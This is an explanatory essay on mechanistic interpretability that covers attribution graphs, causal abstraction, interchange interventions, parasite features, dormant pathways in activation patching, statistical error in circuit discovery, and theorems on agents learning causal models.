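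Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more systematically by comparing the influence that a graph assigned to one feature over another with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked the influences in exactly the right order. When they made the same change to the substitute and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a long chain of arrows is less reliable than a short one.

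In these interventions, the researchers hold the changed activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output, such as the switch from "Austin" to "Sacramento", as the most important test.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The published examples come from these successes, so they show that a mechanism can occur, but not how often it does.

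### Later tools and models

These graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information a head moved but not why it attended to one token rather than another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a way to explain attention through interactions between features.

Other researchers can now repeat such studies on models whose weights are public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that produces attribution graphs. The library's users can also set features to chosen values and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts, according to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. People without access to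 a model's weights cannot run these experiments, so a refused applicant could not trace the bank's program.

Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and its mechanisms may not carry over to the more capable models that have since replaced it. Researchers still use GPT-2 small, partly because they can compare new findings with the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looks for features associated with GPT-2 small's mistakes on the same task, and reports that the model answered 79.7% of prompts correctly. The 99.3% figure from Wang and colleagues counts any sentence in which the correct name was more probable than the other name, even if a third word was more probable than both.

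A well-known circuit is less useful for testing whether AI systems can do this research themselves. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 described the name mover heads and the heads that suppress the repeated name, although it credited the discovery to Anthropic. Such an answer may come from the published literature, so it doesn't show that the system can find a circuit by experiment.

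## When do internal experiments show which algorithm a network runs?

Researchers who trace a circuit usually get a list of components. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, but no one can tell from a list of those heads what the network calculates. Most readers would want a much shorter explanation: the network finds the name that occurs twice and outputs the other one. This explanation describes a procedure with a few variables, each with a meaning, and it could be wrong even if the list of heads is right. To support it, researchers have to show that parts of the network represent those variables and affect one another as the procedure requires.

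The explanation also has to be simpler than the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, but such an interpretation doesn't make the circuit easier to understand.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a match between a detailed causal model and a simpler one. The computer scientists Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published influential definitions in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and others developed them for neural networks. The network and the algorithm both count as structural causal models. Suppose we intervene on the network and translate the resulting state into the algorithm's terms. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if we always get the same result by translating the intervention and carrying it out on the algorithm.

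Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. Run gives the values of all the variables at the end of the calculation. The map τ translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The equation must hold for every intervention that ω covers, and every state of the algorithm must correspond to at least one state of the network.

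*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation does not specify where in the network each variable lies. A stricter notion, constructive abstraction, gives each of the algorithm's variables its own group of units. The groups do not overlap, and some units may belong to none.

In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a network receives four numbers, each 0 or 1. Its task is to determine whether the first pair and the second pair have the same relation (same or different). Two of its units calculate max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 if the first two numbers are the same, and one is 1 otherwise. Together, these units represent the variable "the first two are the same". The abstraction ignores which unit is 1, because nothing later in the network depends on it.

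### Interchange interventions

Nobody can try every intervention on a large network, so researchers mostly use interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. They run the network on a base input but give some units the values they would have on a second input, called the source. They then make the corresponding swap in the proposed algorithm and compare its output with the network's.

Suppose we think a network adds three numbers by calculating S = a + b and then S + c. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 7). S is 9 for the source, so the algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12 after the swap. Each of these three invented networks has two hidden units and always adds correctly:

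| First unit | Second unit | Output after swapping the first unit | Output after swapping the second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | c | 12 | 10 |
| a | b + c | 9 | 13 |
| 0.6(a + b) + 0.8c | −0.8(a + b) + 0.6c | 15.52 | 6.48 |

Only the network in the top row has a unit that behaves like S. Changing the inputs and observing the outputs would not reveal this, because all three networks return the same sums.

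*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap. If the task has only two possible answers, an accuracy of 50% may not be evidence that the network runs the algorithm, since a useless swap could produce agreement about half the time.

Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a related test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. Researchers swap values that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is right, and check whether the network performs as before. If a unit represents S, replacing its value on (1, 2, 3) with its value on (0, 3, 8) shouldn't change the output, because S is 3 in both cases. The output stays at 6 in the network that adds a and b first, but changes to 5 or 12, depending on which unit is swapped, in the one that adds b and c first. Researchers also replace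 activations that should be irrelevant under the hypothesis with values from random inputs.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) places causal scrubbing on the boundary between testing a simplified model and measuring the effect of selected components. A unit that affects nothing would pass the scrubbing test for S, because replacing its value would never change the output. Interchange interventions are better evidence that a network uses a variable when the swap changes the algorithm's output.

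### Learning where a variable lies

The network in the bottom row of the table does contain S, but spread over both units. If p and q are the units' values, then 0.6p − 0.8q = S and 0.8p + 0.6q = c. Switching to these combinations amounts to rotating the axes on which we plot p and q, and it allows an interchange intervention on S alone:

1. Rotate. The base values (4.2, −0.6) become (3, 3), and the source values (11, −3) become (9, 7).
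2. Swap the first coordinate, which gives (9, 3).
3. Rotate back to p = 7.8 and q = −5.4, and let the network continue. Its output is 1.4p − 0.2q = 12, as in the algorithm.

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so distributed alignment search learns it from examples. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that training adjusts only the rotation, keeping the network and the algorithm fixed, so that the network's output after a swap matches the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues report that, in a network trained on the same-or-different task, researchers could not match sets of individual units to the algorithm's variables, but could find a match after applying a rotation.

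This search selects a map that makes the test succeed, so researchers measure accuracy on pairs they did not use for training. The result still depends on how complicated a map they allow.

### Any algorithm can match any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that an arbitrarily complex map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. The proof requires five conditions:

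- One could list the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so each layer keeps all the information about the input.
- For every possible answer, each layer has some set of activations that would make the network give it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables a place.
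- The network performs the task correctly.

These conditions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights is almost certain to meet the second, if one ignores rounding.

To see why the theorem is plausible, suppose a swap takes S from (4, 5, 7) and c from (1, 2, 3). The activations identify both inputs, so a sufficiently complicated map can look up the algorithm's answer, 12, and select activations that make the network output 12. This works whether or not the network calculates S, because the map itself contains the algorithm.

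Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps for Pythia, a family of open language models, using the task Wang and colleagues had studied, completing sentences about two people. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA (Mary, John, John, Mary). When the maps were small neural networks, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on untrained language models with random weights. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

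They then followed a model with 410 million weights through its training. It began to do the task after about 3,000 steps. An eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers gave a perfect match only as training advanced. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy tracked the model's own performance more closely.

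This pattern suggests that a complex map can do the calculation itself, while a simple map works only if the network has already done most of it. But linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the language model itself, so even they may have learned part of it.

### What linear maps assume

A linear map can rotate and stretch the activations, but it cannot store an arbitrary look-up table, so an algorithm can fail the test if the search is restricted to linear maps. On the same-or-different task, linear maps matched the algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests where the network represents the intermediate variables. Non-linear maps matched it almost perfectly in all three layers.

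The restriction assumes that networks encode concepts along straight directions in activation space, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to support it because the accuracy of linear maps followed Pythia's own performance more closely than the accuracy of non-linear maps did, but they say they cannot justify this inference formally. If a network encodes a variable in some other way, a linear search may miss it. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that encode a symbol's position by the size of a pattern of activations instead of its direction. They know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a non-linearly encoded causal variable.

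Linear maps can also succeed for the wrong reason. One hypothesis about how language models add two-digit numbers is that they carry a 1, as people learn to do at school. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Suppose one layer of a network holds t, the tens digit of the answer, and d, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that later layers use t but ignore d.

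For 27 + 64, t is 9 and d is 1. A linear map can define u = d and v = t − d, so u is 1 and v is 8. If we replace u with its value from 18 + 11, which is 0, keep v and map back, then t = u + v = 8 and the network outputs 81. The match is perfect, even though changing d alone would have had no effect.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is named after such false links, which join a direction that distinguishes inputs to a causally unrelated direction that steers the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create a parasite feature if both directions exist and the inputs are well enough separated. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can too.

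Researchers demonstrated the problem using a rule that no competent speaker follows. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, they found a map that made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, as if "the woman next to the counter" required "are".

The carry is a more worrying case because a network could plausibly use one to add. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, solves over 99% of two-digit additions, but searches using rotations had not found a carry in it. *Parasite Features* reports that a slightly more flexible map, which also applied a linear transformation to two of the rotated dimensions, matched the algorithm well. Removing those two dimensions from the model's activations lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them for addition. The researchers acknowledge that other components might have compensated for the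 loss, and that the model might still represent a carry non-linearly.

### Several circuits and algorithms in one network

Even without a false link, the evidence may fit more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards for explaining a network guarantee a unique explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Some researchers find a circuit and then interpret it, while others propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network, so they tried both.

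Neither approach guaranteed a single answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarises the results: several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, a single circuit had several interpretations, and several algorithms causally matched the same network. The number of valid explanations grew greatly with the size of the network.

Addition shows how several algorithms can match one network. Suppose a network copies a, b and c into three separate units, and its output unit adds all three in one step. If we replace the values of the a and b units with their values from another input, the network's output matches that of an algorithm that adds a and b first, under the same swap. Replacing b and c matches an algorithm that adds b and c first, and the same goes for a and c. Each of these algorithms has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, with no rotation or complicated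 map, even though the network never calculates any of their intermediate sums.

Researchers have since looked for alternative circuits in larger models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes tests on pretrained language models from three families. For each question, the researchers tried every subset of the neurons that a typical study would report. They often found alternative circuits when a model was unsure of its answer, and less often when it was confident.

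Networks that behave identically can also differ inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 small networks trained to track whether the number of ones so far in a sequence is odd or even. All were 100% accurate. For each network, the researchers looked for the smallest set of units that could carry this information from one input to another more than 90% of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An engineer who has mapped one network therefore cannot assume that another with the same behaviour has the same circuit.

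Different circuits might still be versions of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found circuits with different components but identical functions in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits from different, defensible choices of analysis were not functionally interchangeable. The two results are not directly comparable, since the first concerns changes in the inputs and the second concerns changes in the method. Researchers have to test in each case whether two circuits do the same job.

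### Is a match enough for an explanation?

One response to the theorem is to prefer the simplest map that works. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, because a complex probe can learn a fact that the network does not use. They proposed control tasks to detect memorisation and ways of weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity, but Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never settled. Preferring simple maps also does not exclude parasite features, since the false carry needed only a subtraction.

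Geiger and colleagues give a different reply. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even if only a complicated map shows the match, because the map lets us control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they say that not every such match explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried. If a child solves the same-or-different task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we would expect her to solve it with arrows too.

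In support, they cite Huang and colleagues, who found that locating variables with linear maps helped to predict how a model would handle variants of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers might receive the price in a different currency. Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the maps learned for Pythia, using different names for training and testing, and the maps no longer matched the algorithm well.

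Tests on new inputs are therefore good at detecting a map that has memorised its examples, but they do not detect every false match. The map that created a carry from t and d would work for every pair of two-digit additions. To expose it, we would have to change d alone or remove it, and see that the network's answer stayed the same.

Other researchers doubt that having several valid explanations is a defect. Joshi and colleagues hold that evidence identifies a class of explanations that the available tests cannot distinguish, rather than a single true one. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Descriptions can also differ only in how much detail they include. Geiger and colleagues mention that a program can be correctly described as running both "stochastic gradient descent", a general method of training networks,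 and "Adam", a particular version of it.

This defence works for descriptions at different levels of detail, but the three ways of adding a, b and c are all at the same level. All three correctly describe what the network would output after certain swaps, but none correctly describes the steps it takes, because it adds the three numbers at once. Someone who only wants to predict the effect of such a swap can use any of them, but an engineer who wants to repair the step that adds a and b will find no such step.

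## What must hold before an internal experiment supports a causal claim?

A researcher can overwrite an activation correctly, measure the change in the output exactly, and still draw a false conclusion about how the network works. To infer the network's normal operation from that measurement, she must make assumptions about the components she left unchanged, the values she inserted, and the path by which those values affected the output.

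### Components that stand in for one another

Suppose a network outputs max(a, b), the larger of two activations, and both are 5. Setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 5. A researcher who ablates one component at a time might wrongly assume that a component plays no part if ablating it alone changes nothing. She would then leave both a and b out of the circuit, although the output depends only on them. The output is overdetermined, as in the case of the applicant with two failings.

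*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) recommends activating inactive components as well as deactivating active ones. If components a and b both start at 0, setting either to 5 raises the output to 5, which shows that both can affect it.

Some causes appear only when researchers change several components together. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets, so nobody can test every set. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search that adds the most influential component to a set at each step. If the search works by ablation, it would fail when the output is max(a, b) and the two values are equal, because ablating either component alone has no effect.

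Redundancy can also partly hide a component's effect. Suppose either of two inputs alone raises a later unit's activation to 4.8, and both together raise it to 5. Removing one input lowers the activation by only 4%, so researchers who keep only components with larger effects would discard both. In Mueller's example, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both help predict the names of countries. The two neurons may always be active together on a narrow set of questions, so more varied questions would help separate their effects.

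Mueller concedes that nobody had yet found exact overdetermination in a large language model. Components' contributions usually add up, so ablating one component reveals its effect. But if networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablating components one at a time will miss those kinds more often and give a biased picture of the network.

However, networks can compensate for an ablation. When Wang and colleagues removed GPT-2 small's name mover heads, other heads took over, and in 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues called similar behaviour the "hydra effect". Suppose head A contributes 3 to a logit difference, and a backup head contributes 2 only when A is missing. Ablating A then lowers the difference by just 1, from 3 to 2. A researcher who concludes that A normally contributes 1 has assumed that the ablation left the rest of the network unchanged.

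She can check by holding the backup at its original value of 0 while she ablates A. The difference then falls from 3 to 0. Both results are correct, because deleting A would lower the difference by 1, but A contributes 3 in a normal run. To find the backup, she has to ablate A and then search again.

Arrows in a circuit diagram can also mislead, because one component may strongly affect a second, and the second may strongly affect the output, while the first has almost no effect on the output. An example from the philosopher Ned Hall has the same structure. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved him, but he would also have survived without the boulder.

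If researchers keep only the components that affect the output, they may lose the explanation of how the important ones arise. A published circuit for continuing numbered lists in a small Pythia model included a feature for "the next item", with nothing leading into it. Mueller looked for causes of this feature rather than of the output, and found that features for particular numbers fed into features for lists of numbers, which fed into features for increasing sequences.

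### Values that never occur together

Ablation and patching can put a network into a state that no input produces. Mueller repeats an example in which two neurons' activations always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre, so mean ablation gives the pair a value it never has. Patching one neuron at a time can do the same. If the pair is (1, 0) for one input and (0, 1) for another, copying only the second neuron's value into the first run gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle even though each neuron has the value 1 on one of the inputs.

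A researcher who patches activations assumes that later components respond to the patched state as they would to a normal one. To test this, she can compare the combination of patched activations with combinations recorded on real inputs, and repeat the experiment with other replacement values. Requiring every patched state to be natural would be too strict, because any patch combines parts of two runs. An unusual combination is a problem only if later components respond to what is unusual about it.

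### Dormant pathways

A patch can also produce the expected output by a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when researchers patch along a single direction in activation space, as distributed alignment search allows. If v is a direction of length 1, and p_A and p_B are the positions of two runs along it, patching from run A into run B gives

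act_B + (p_A − p_B)v.

Their small example is a network with three hidden units. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, unit 2 is always 0, and the output is 2 × (unit 2) + (unit 3). The network therefore returns its input, and unit 1 has no effect on the output.

The activations are (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5. Suppose we patch from the second run into the first along a direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces this output by using a difference in unit 1, which does not affect the output, to activate unit 2, which is normally dormant. Unit 3, which carries the input, has not changed, so the result does not prove that the direction carries the input, although it appears to.

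Makelov and colleagues report a real case in GPT-2 small, where a direction in one feed-forward layer seemed to encode the order of the two names in a sentence, although Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributed very little. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction elsewhere that did encode the order, and confirmed its role with further experiments. Edits to a model's stored facts may also work through dormant pathways, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could change facts at layers that causal tracing had not identified.

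Patching assumes that a patch acts only through the pathway the network normally uses, and that assumption fails here. To detect the failure, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of the direction that the next step ignores and patch along what remains. If most of the effect disappears, they suspect an illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, show in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this check can reject a good direction. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that unit 3 carries the input, and patching it alone gives an output of 5. But some changes that involve unit 3 don't affect the output, such as raising it by 2 while lowering unit 2 by 1. Removing the part of unit 3's direction, (0, 0, 1), that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this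 remainder gives only 1.8. The same calculation for the misleading direction gives 2.6, so the check favours the misleading direction here.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They see such directions as facts about how networks represent information, and say the small network can be described as computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching the feed-forward directions produced the predicted answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model did the task correctly 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the patch reduced the difference between the two names' logits, and that difference can shrink without changing the answer.

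The reply is a valid criticism of the check but doesn't remove the problem. Deleting units 1 and 2 would leave the network copying its input as before, whereas deleting unit 3 would stop it. Ablation therefore exposes the dormant pathway, as it exposed the false carry in Llama. It also helps to look at which unit values the output responds to. The misleading patch sets unit 2 to 2, a value it never takes, while the other patch sets unit 3 to a value it takes whenever the input is 5.

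### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify, before interpreting such results, the quantity they want to know, the interventions they allow, and the hypotheses that the evidence cannot distinguish. In the three-unit network, the quantity might be how often a patch makes the output equal the other run's input. If the only interventions are patches along one direction at a time, "unit 3 carries the input" and "units 1 and 2 carry it together" both predict success every time, but ablations would distinguish them.

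Their main example is the chat model that refuses some requests. The figures in this table are invented.

| Level | Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | The model refuses 90% of requests when one layer shows a certain pattern of activations, and 10% otherwise | Researchers can predict refusal from this layer | The layer produces refusals |
| Intervention | Writing the pattern into the layer raises refusals on the test prompts from 40% to 70% | Changing this layer changes how often the model refuses such prompts | This is the only mechanism for refusal, or it will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) |
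| Counterfactual | The model complied with one harmful request, but refuses it when researchers rerun it with the pattern | This change would have made the model refuse this request | The same change would work on other requests |

The average in the second row doesn't show how individual requests changed. The pattern may have turned 30% of them from compliance to refusal, or turned 45% to refusal and 15% to compliance. Researchers can find out by rerunning every request and counting the changes in each direction.

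Even a reliable effect on refusals does not show what the pattern represents. It could be danger, or a formal tone that the model often uses when it refuses. Joshi and colleagues therefore distinguish a way of controlling behaviour from a variable that the model uses to represent a concept. Showing that a pattern is such a variable requires further evidence, such as that it also affects refusals in new settings and has little effect on unrelated behaviour.

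### Recovering meaningful variables from activations

Before researchers can intervene on a concept such as sentiment, they have to find it in the activations. Causal representation learning studies when this is possible. It usually assumes that meaningful variables c produced the observations x through an unknown process g, so that x = g(c). It then looks for conditions under which an algorithm can recover c from x, except for the order and scale of the variables.

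Reconstructing the data well is not enough to support a causal claim. Suppose a set of recordings mixes speech at volume s with music at volume m. One algorithm describes each recording by s and m, and another by s + m and s − m. Both descriptions contain all the information, so they reconstruct the recordings equally well, but only the first has a separate number for each source of sound.

Pairs of recordings can determine which of the two descriptions to choose. If only the speech changes, by 2 units, the first description changes by (2, 0) and the second by (2, 2). An algorithm that minimizes how many numbers change will choose the first. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which use pairs of texts in a similar way. If the training data meet certain conditions, these autoencoders provably recover the concepts that vary.

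The guarantee does not cover separating concepts that always change together. If speech and music both rise by 2 in every pair, the first description changes by (2, 2) and the second by (4, 0), so the algorithm will select the second. If the sentiment of the training texts changes only when their topic does, the method cannot isolate sentiment. Other sources of evidence include data from several settings and deliberate interventions on the variables.

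How much separation researchers need depends on their purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require isolating only the group of dimensions that related concepts share, whereas editing one piece of knowledge requires isolating its individual variable. In either case, the guarantee concerns the variables that produced the text, so researchers still have to intervene on the network to test whether it uses them.

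Ordinary sparse autoencoders have no such guarantee, because many lists of features can reconstruct the same activations while using few features at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), by Patrick Leask and colleagues, reports that about a third of a larger autoencoder's features were missing from a smaller one. According to Lin and Liu, Leask's team inserted features from the larger autoencoder into the smaller one to see whether they added anything new. In another experiment, features from the larger autoencoder broke down into combinations of features from the smaller one.

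Lin and Liu conclude that autoencoders do not recover a network's own basic features. The missing third is weak evidence for this, since a pocket dictionary also leaves out words, and that does not make the words in a larger dictionary arbitrary. The second result is more troubling because, if a feature for penguins turned out to be a blend of features for birds and cold places, an experiment on it would change both, and researchers could not tell which had affected the output.

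### Do researchers state their assumptions?

Lin and Liu examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on the assumptions needed for identification, although six discussed some of them. Five used a measure of success, such as the effect of a patch, to support a causal claim without separately arguing that the measure justified the claim. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found none with a section on these assumptions.

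The second result is very weak evidence, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year and venue, and an abstract cannot contain a section on assumptions. The two coders agreed on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The number of papers that substituted a measure of success for an argument was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. Lin and Liu chose the first ten papers deliberately and had one person code them, so the figures from those papers don't show how common the problem is either. They acknowledge these limits.

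A paper may also contain tests without having a section for them. Lin and Liu record no test in Wang and colleagues' paper that could have refuted its causal claim. But Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete by searching for differences between it and the full model, and the circuit did poorly.

Even if the audit's statistics are weak, its proposal is reasonable. A paper that makes a causal claim should list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how its conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. For activation patching, the list would include that the circuit contains all the relevant pathways, that patching does not activate dormant ones, and that the chosen measure captures the behaviour in question. Economists already do this. Lin and Liu admit that authors could fill an assumptions section with stock phrases, and they want reviewers to look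 for real tests.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers. They found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence, often because of verbs such as "encodes". They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

### Sampling error

Researchers usually estimate a component's importance by averaging its effect over a sample of prompts, so a different sample may produce a different circuit. Suppose they keep every head with an average effect above 5%, and ten heads have true effects of almost exactly 5%. Each of these heads will pass in about half of all samples. If the errors are independent, two samples will agree on all ten heads only about once in a thousand times.

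*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of this variance in EAP-IG, an automated method for finding circuits. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which Craig Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. Some points in its brain appeared to respond because the researchers tested a great many points and deliberately did not correct for that. Someone who tests all 144 heads in GPT-2 small at the usual 5% level should expect about seven false positives if no head matters.

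Asiaee proposes a remedy called certified interventional fidelity. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers and gives each test a score from 0 to 1. With n tests chosen at random, the true average then lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points.

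This formula applies only if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. A researcher who checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good is more likely to be misled. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, whose wider margins remain valid however often the researcher checks. If the researcher tests suspected failures more often, the method gives those tests less weight so that the average still describes the original range of interventions.

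Asiaee applied this to circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the task that Wang and colleagues had studied. Restoring the circuits recovered 95.9% to 97.2% of the model's normal behaviour. After 2,000 tests, the simplest confidence sequence had a margin of 7 points, far too wide to rank the circuits. Another kind, which is narrower when scores vary little, reduced the margin to about half a point.

The choice of interventions can matter much more than the margin. Asiaee also reduced one layer of a digit-recognising network from 512 units to 256, then compared the smaller network with the original while swapping activations between images. The two networks agreed in 99.0% of tests when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. A claim that the smaller network is faithful could therefore pass or fail depending on which swaps it covers.

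Researchers can also mislead themselves by choosing the layer where an intervention works best and then reporting that it works there. Eftekharizadeh avoided this by fixing the layers before looking at the effects of intervening, and by analysing the final test questions only once. The pattern for the expert's opinion had a clearly larger effect than a random pattern with matching geometry, so it would have passed without the control that used scrambled records. Eftekharizadeh also measured the size of each alteration, because interventions along two directions of equal length can change the activations by different amounts. In the three-unit network, patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 moves the activations by 4 along unit 3 but by about 2.8 along the misleading direction.

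More tests cannot reveal a dormant pathway. In that network, patching along the misleading direction gives the predicted output for every pair of inputs, so a certificate would put the success rate close to 100%. Asiaee says explicitly that the method addresses estimation, not identification.

### Does a method that works need a guarantee?

Neel Nanda, a co-author of the paper on dormant pathways, argued with colleagues in 2025 for a pragmatic approach to interpretability. Joshi and colleagues summarise this approach as choosing test tasks that, if solved, would bring researchers closer to their real goal, and judging methods by results on those tasks instead of by internal measures. Such methods have had successes. Concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve, and adding a direction to a model's activations can make it refuse requests. If a method also works on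 tasks its developers held back, a pragmatist may see no need to prove that it identifies the model's real variables.

Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would fit the test results but fail elsewhere. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when the question is rephrased, and probes that fail on new kinds of text. Testing on held-out examples of the same kind as the training examples would not reveal such failures. If researchers state their assumptions, for instance that sentiment and topic varied separately in the training texts, a developer knows what to check before using the method somewhere new.

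The pragmatist is right about cases where we can measure the goal itself. If grandmasters play better after studying a concept, that improvement is enough. The case for identification is stronger when nobody can test the real conditions in advance, as with a safeguard against jailbreaks that don't exist yet. But a guarantee protects against those jailbreaks only if its assumptions still hold for them, which is also hard to check. Joshi and colleagues say their framework should help predict which changes in conditions will make a method fail, but they leave testing such predictions in advance to future work.

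## Does a model that predicts well learn the causes at work in the world?

If researchers worked out exactly how a bank's network turns a loan application into a score, they would know what causes the score. They would also learn why borrowers default, but only if the network had learned to represent those causes.

A model can predict accurately without learning the causes at work in the world. In the example of overdrafts and missed payments, overdrafts cause missed payments in system A, and missed payments cause overdrafts in system B. The best possible predictor is the same for both systems, so studying it could not reveal which one produced the records. This conclusion does not apply to a program that has to keep performing well while somebody changes how the world works.

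### Agents that cope with changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem about agents, which are programs that make decisions and receive a score that depends on the decision and the environment. An agent's regret is the gap between the best possible average score and its own. If the regret stays low across a large enough set of changes to the environment, the agent's decisions under those changes determine an approximate causal model of the environment. The model is exact if the regret is zero. When the regret is small, the possible errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing.

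The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine the score. Diagnosing a patient usually meets this condition, but treating one does not.
- No single way of deciding is best however the environment behaves.
- The agent does well under every local intervention, which changes a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing it or adding a constant. This includes interventions on hidden variables and random mixtures of interventions.
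- The variables in the environment include all common causes.

Even then there are rare exceptions, such as a variable that affects how much the score varies but not its average.

The proof involves finding the point where the agent's decision switches. Suppose an agent has to flag or clear each bank customer without seeing the account. It earns 3 points for flagging someone who misses a payment, 2 points for clearing someone who pays, and nothing for a mistake. If p is the probability of a missed payment, flagging is better when 3p > 2(1 − p), or p > 0.4.

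Suppose the bank forces a randomly chosen share q of accounts into overdraft, covers the payment for all the others, and tells the agent the value of q. The probability of a missed payment becomes q × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). In system A this is 0.8q, so an agent with no regret starts flagging when q passes 0.5. In system B it is 0.5q, so the agent starts flagging when q passes 0.8. An observer who does not know which system is in place can vary q, note the value at which the decision switches, and divide 0.4 by that value to get P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)).

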